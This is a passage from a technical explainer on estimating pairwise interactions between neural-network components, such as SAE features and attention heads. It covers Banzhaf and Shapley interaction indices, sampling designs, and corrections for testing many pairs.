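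These percentages are probably too low. The pairwise model has 137 coefficients fitted to 256 measurements, so its error on new coalitions is about 256/(256 − 137), or 2.2, times the variance that pairs leave unexplained. The additive model has only 17 coefficients, so its error rises by about 7%. Correcting for both would raise the 76% to about 88%.

The pairwise model ranked new coalitions better than the additive model in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, although the average rank correlation rose only from 0.978 to 0.996. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair effects with 120 randomly chosen three-way effects, the rankings got worse in every combination, so the improvement does not come just from fitting more coefficients.

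Interactions also depend on how the researcher divides the layer's activity into components. Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same sum and then ablated those. The unexplained share rose in all 18 combinations. In Mistral, it rose from 0.022 to 0.120 for subject-verb agreement but only from 0.0646 to 0.0656 for comparing numbers.

The unexplained share also depends on the size of the ablation. Removing only half of each contribution lowered it in eight of the nine combinations checked. This is expected if the later computation curves gently, because halving the contributions then roughly halves the separate effects but quarters the second differences.

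They found much larger interactions when they added features to change the model's behaviour. They combined 16 fixed features in Llama and measured its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. But in five of the 14 subjects, the pairwise model predicted new combinations less well than the additive one. Using accuracy as the measure may have created some of these interactions.

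Ma and colleagues resampled the prompts 1,000 times to calculate confidence intervals. The interval for Mistral's 0.015 runs from 0.0146 to 0.0158, though it may be too narrow if prompts share templates. It describes the typical amount of interaction among a prompt's most active features. It can't be used to tell whether any particular pair interacts, because the 16 features differ between prompts. To test one pair, a researcher would need prompts on which both features are active, and the conclusion would apply only to such prompts.

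### How their average differs from the Shapley index

Because every coalition is equally likely in this design, the pair effects in the fitted model estimate the Banzhaf interaction index. To measure how much pairs explain, Ma and colleagues sum the squares of these effects. Squaring removes the signs, so the sum doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy. A pair whose second differences cancel across contexts adds nothing to the sum.

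The table compares the weights of the two indices for a pair among 16 features.

| Other features intact | Banzhaf weight | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|
| None or all 14 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 5 to 9 | 82% | 33% |
| All other sizes | 18% | 53% |

Reweighting the existing data would not give a reliable Shapley index. The index includes each pair's interaction when none or all of the other features are intact, which can only be measured with coalitions of at most two or at least 14 features. On average, fewer than two of the 384 sampled coalitions are that small or large.

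Ma and colleagues chose independent sampling because it splits the variance exactly into parts for single features, pairs and larger sets, which Shapley-type weights would not do. As a check, they also kept each feature with probability 0.75, which gives more weight to nearly intact models. Pair effects still improved the rankings in all nine combinations they tested.

### Crosscoder features

A crosscoder is like an SAE, but learns one set of features for several layers together. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures interactions at the neurons of a feed-forward block. The dominant feature at each neuron is the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. Any other feature's interaction with the dominant one is the size of that other feature's contribution, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights and a constant.

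This metric comes from an upper bound on the error of ignoring every feature except the dominant one, so it measures potential rather than actual interaction and can be positive when the second difference is zero. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If two features contribute 3 and 2, the neuron outputs 3 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 5 with both, so the second difference is zero. If they contribute 3 and −2, the outputs are 3, 0 and 1, and the second difference is −2. With an output weight of 1 and ignoring the constant, the metric is 2 in both cases.

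The metric takes much less computation than coalition values, so it can serve as a penalty during training. In an experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron of the middle layer. A crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Ablations guided by Shapley-Taylor scores gave qualitatively similar results. This supports using the metric to find important features, but it doesn't show that the metric estimates the pair index.

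### Sampling the index for one pair

A researcher can estimate a pair's Shapley interaction index without measuring every coalition.

1. Draw a context size s from 0 to n − 2, with each size equally likely.
2. Draw a context S of that size from the other n − 2 components, with each such context equally likely.
3. Measure v with neither component of the pair, with i, with j, and with both, using the same prompts and the same replacement values each time.
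4. Calculate the second difference.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are m second differences, and average them.

Steps 1 and 2 are the two-stage draw that Grabisch and colleagues describe. This draw selects a context S with probability 1/(n − 1) × s! (n − 2 − s)! / (n − 2)!, which equals the Shapley weight w(S). The expected value of each second difference, and of their average, is therefore the index. Measurement noise with mean zero doesn't change this.

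The standard error is the standard deviation of the sampled second differences divided by √m. In the four-component example, where the index for a and b is +0.33, the second difference is −2 in two thirds of draws and +5 in the rest. Its standard deviation is 3.3, so after 100 draws the standard error is 0.33, as large as the index. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,100 draws.

Drawing the same number of contexts of each size is usually more efficient. The estimate stays unbiased, and differences between sizes no longer add to its error. In this example, all contexts of the same size have the same second difference, so one draw per size gives the exact index, (−2 − 2 + 5)/3 ≈ 0.33.

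Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, sample contexts in a similar way for a robot controller, treating parts of its input as the players and task success as v. They represent context sizes evenly but state that the resulting average does not approximate the Shapley interaction index. If they used every size from 0 to n − 2 and drew contexts uniformly within each size, the average's expected value would be exactly that index. Anyone who uses such an average should describe the sampling well enough for readers to tell which index it estimates.

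### When shared samples reduce the error

Step 3 uses the same prompts and replacement values for all four outcomes so that the variation the outcomes share cancels. If a prompt is easy and raises all four scores by 2 points, the second difference adds those 2 points twice and subtracts them twice. If component i matters more on one prompt than on another, that variation also cancels, provided that i's effect doesn't depend on j.

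Suppose the score in each of the four outcomes has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, while the second difference computed on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5. Using four unrelated prompts for the four outcomes would give a second difference with a standard deviation of 4. Using the same prompt for all four keeps it at 0.5, so the researcher needs 1/64 as many runs for the same precision.

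Sharing can also make the error larger. Aghilar and colleagues show in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that sharing reduces the error exactly when the four covariances between outcomes that differ by one component have a larger sum than the other two covariances. Those are the covariance between "neither" and "both" and the covariance between "only i" and "only j". The condition fails, for example, if a replacement value raises the scores with neither and with both but lowers the scores with only i and with only j. The errors then add up, and in the worst case the variance is four times as large as with independent samples.

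In their three-way parity example the condition failed, and sharing made the variance about 1.2 times as large. The condition held for all 45 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, where sharing reduced the variance by factors of 108 to 9,807 (median 886). However, they compared their estimator with one that draws a different context for each of the four outcomes. Few researchers would do that, so these factors don't show how much reusing prompts within the same context helps.

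### Many pairs from the same runs

With 144 heads, sampling 100 contexts separately for each of the 10,296 pairs would require about 4.1 million coalition values, each averaged over prompts. Several methods reduce this number by using each value for many pairs.

*SHAP-IQ* estimates each pair's index, which is a weighted sum of all the coalition values, from a random sample of coalitions. The researcher multiplies each sampled coalition's value by the pair's weight for that coalition, divides by the probability of drawing it, and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased, and every measured coalition contributes to the estimate for every pair.

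The disadvantage is that variation shared by the four outcomes in a context no longer cancels. In a simple version for the three-component network, with uniformly drawn coalitions, the variance for a and c is about 15 times as large as with direct sampling for the same number of runs. Using every run for every pair can more than make up for this when there are thousands of pairs.

In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) obtain the pair indices from a weighted least-squares fit to the sampled coalitions. They prove that the exact version of this fit gives the Shapley interaction index for pairs. A fit for all pairs among 144 heads has 10,441 coefficients, so it needs at least that many coalitions unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

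One such assumption is that only a few interactions matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use it in *SPEX*, which chooses coalitions in a pattern that lets a decoding algorithm find the few large interactions. SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also assume that when a set of inputs has a large joint effect, its smaller subsets usually have effects too. They fit decision trees to the model's outputs and compute the interactions from the trees, which takes about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in a question-answering language model and found interactions within and between layers.

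Heidari and Rabusseau instead fit a tensor network, a compact formula for the whole table of coalition values. For predictions about molecules, as few as 50 model runs gave Shapley values whose cosine similarity to the exact values was above 0.99. They report that sampling methods such as SHAP-IQ need 10 to 100 times as many runs.

Calculating indices from a fitted model adds no sampling error, but the model may be wrong. If it leaves out a pair, that pair's fitted index is zero whether or not the pair is separable. A researcher can correct such errors by sampling contexts as before and measuring how much the real second differences exceed the fitted ones. Adding the average excess to the fitted index gives an unbiased estimate if she draws these contexts independently of the fit. The standard error depends only on the excess, so the estimate is more precise when the model fits well. A poor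 fit adds noise without introducing bias.

Screening single components before testing pairs also saves runs. Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, screen the input variables of a regression, keeping each one that has a detectable effect on its own, averaged over the others. Reducing 144 components to 20 would leave 190 pairs. But Hung and colleagues point out that the method misses variables whose effects cancel in the average, as in parity. Screening by Shapley values would have the same weakness.

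### Sampling error and variation across prompts

An estimated index can differ from its true average because the researcher sampled only some contexts or only some prompts. Sampling more contexts reduces only the first source of error.

Suppose a pair's true index varies across prompts with a standard deviation of τ, and its second differences vary across contexts with a standard deviation of σ on each prompt. If she uses P prompts and draws m contexts separately for each, the standard error of the average index is

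√(τ²/P + σ²/(P × m))

With τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, measuring 25 contexts on each of four prompts gives a standard error of 0.27. Four contexts on each of 25 prompts gives 0.14, and one context on each of 100 prompts gives 0.11. All three designs require 400 runs. When prompts are plentiful, the best design therefore uses many prompts with few contexts each.

A sign-flip test across prompts allows for both errors, but only if she draws new contexts for each prompt. In the version of the three-component network where the second difference for a and b is −2 without c and +2 with c, the true index is zero. If she draws one context and uses it for eight prompts, the values are all −2 or all +2, and the p-value is 0.008. Even with four randomly drawn contexts common to all prompts, the values cancel only if she draws each context twice, so she would get a false positive 62.5% of the time. With new draws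 for each prompt, the values are independent and symmetric about zero, so the test is valid.

Repeating the draws on the same prompts isolates the error from sampling coalitions. Ma and colleagues drew five new sets of 384 coalitions for 50 prompts in each of nine combinations. The unexplained share typically varied by 14% between sets, while the rank correlation of the additive model varied by only 0.4%. A prompt's ranking of coalitions was therefore much more stable than its amount of interaction, a difference that resampling the prompts alone would not have revealed.

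### Correcting for many pairs

If none of the 10,296 pairs among 144 heads interact and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, about 515 will be significant by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which limits the probability of any false positive to 5% even if the tests are dependent. For 10,296 pairs, the threshold is 0.05/10,296, or about 0.000005. With B shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), so each pair needs at least 205,919 shuffles, compared with 899 per pair for the 45 pairs among ten components. A sign-flip test also needs at least 19 independent prompts or templates to reach this threshold.

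False-discovery-rate control limits the expected share of false positives among the reported pairs. In Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/10,296, where 10,296 is the number of pairs tested. She then reports the first k pairs. If she reports 200 pairs, the 200th has a p-value of at most 0.00097, and about ten of the 200 may be false positives.

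This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Pair indices share components and prompts, so their dependence may be more complicated. A stricter version is valid under any dependence, but with 10,296 pairs it divides every threshold by about 9.8.

The maximum-statistic test uses the actual dependence between pairs instead of allowing for the worst case. She calculates a t-statistic for each pair by dividing its mean index by its standard error, so that noisy pairs don't dominate. For each shuffle, she picks prompts at random, flips the sign of every pair's index on those prompts, and records the largest absolute t-statistic. A pair's corrected p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as its real absolute t-statistic, with 1 added to both counts as before.

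This test limits the probability of any false positive to 5% if the indices of the non-interacting pairs are jointly symmetric about zero. The limit still holds when other pairs interact, because the largest statistic over all pairs can't be smaller than the largest over the non-interacting ones. If the indices of many pairs rise and fall together across prompts, the maxima are smaller than they would be for independent pairs, and the test detects more interactions than a Bonferroni correction would.

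| Method | What it limits to 5% | Fewest shuffles for 10,296 pairs | Fewest independent prompts for a sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Probability of any false positive | 205,919 per pair | 19 |
| False discovery rate, if 100 pairs pass | Expected share of false positives among reported pairs | 2,059 per pair | 13 |
| Maximum statistic | Probability of any false positive | 19 for all pairs together | 6 |

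These minimums only make a significant result possible. With eight prompts and no real interactions, about 80 of the 10,296 pairs would have the same sign on every prompt by chance. A real interaction would have to stand out from these, so a search through so many pairs needs far more than eight prompts. The maximum-statistic test works well when each reported pair has to be reliable, while false-discovery-rate control is better for listing candidates to examine further.

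### Pairs chosen on the same data

A correction for the number of tests has to count every pair the researcher looked at. If she calculates 10,296 indices and tests only the largest, she has still searched through all of them. If none of the pairs interact and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the largest index will typically be about 0.4 from zero, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0001.

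The estimated size of the interaction is also too large. Among pairs with similar true indices, noise probably raised the highest estimate. Correcting the p-value doesn't remove this bias.

The simplest remedy is to choose pairs on one set of prompts and test them on another that shares no templates with the first. If she selects 20 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold on the second set is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which requires only ten independent prompts. The estimates from the second set are free of the selection bias, but each step uses only part of the data. She should also draw new contexts for the second set, since reusing the first ones would carry over their sampling error.

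The same bias can affect comparisons within a selected group. Kim and Park report that, for pairs with a negative interaction, the later input's contribution was about 3.3 times as large when the earlier input was missing. A negative interaction means that each input contributes more when the other is missing, so the direction of this result follows from how they chose the pairs. If they used the same runs to choose the pairs and to measure the increase, the 3.3 figure is probably too high.

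Selection that doesn't depend on the measured effects causes no such bias. Ma and colleagues chose features by how active they were on the prompt, before ablating any of them, so the choice did not favour features that happened to show large interactions. Their results may not apply to less active features.
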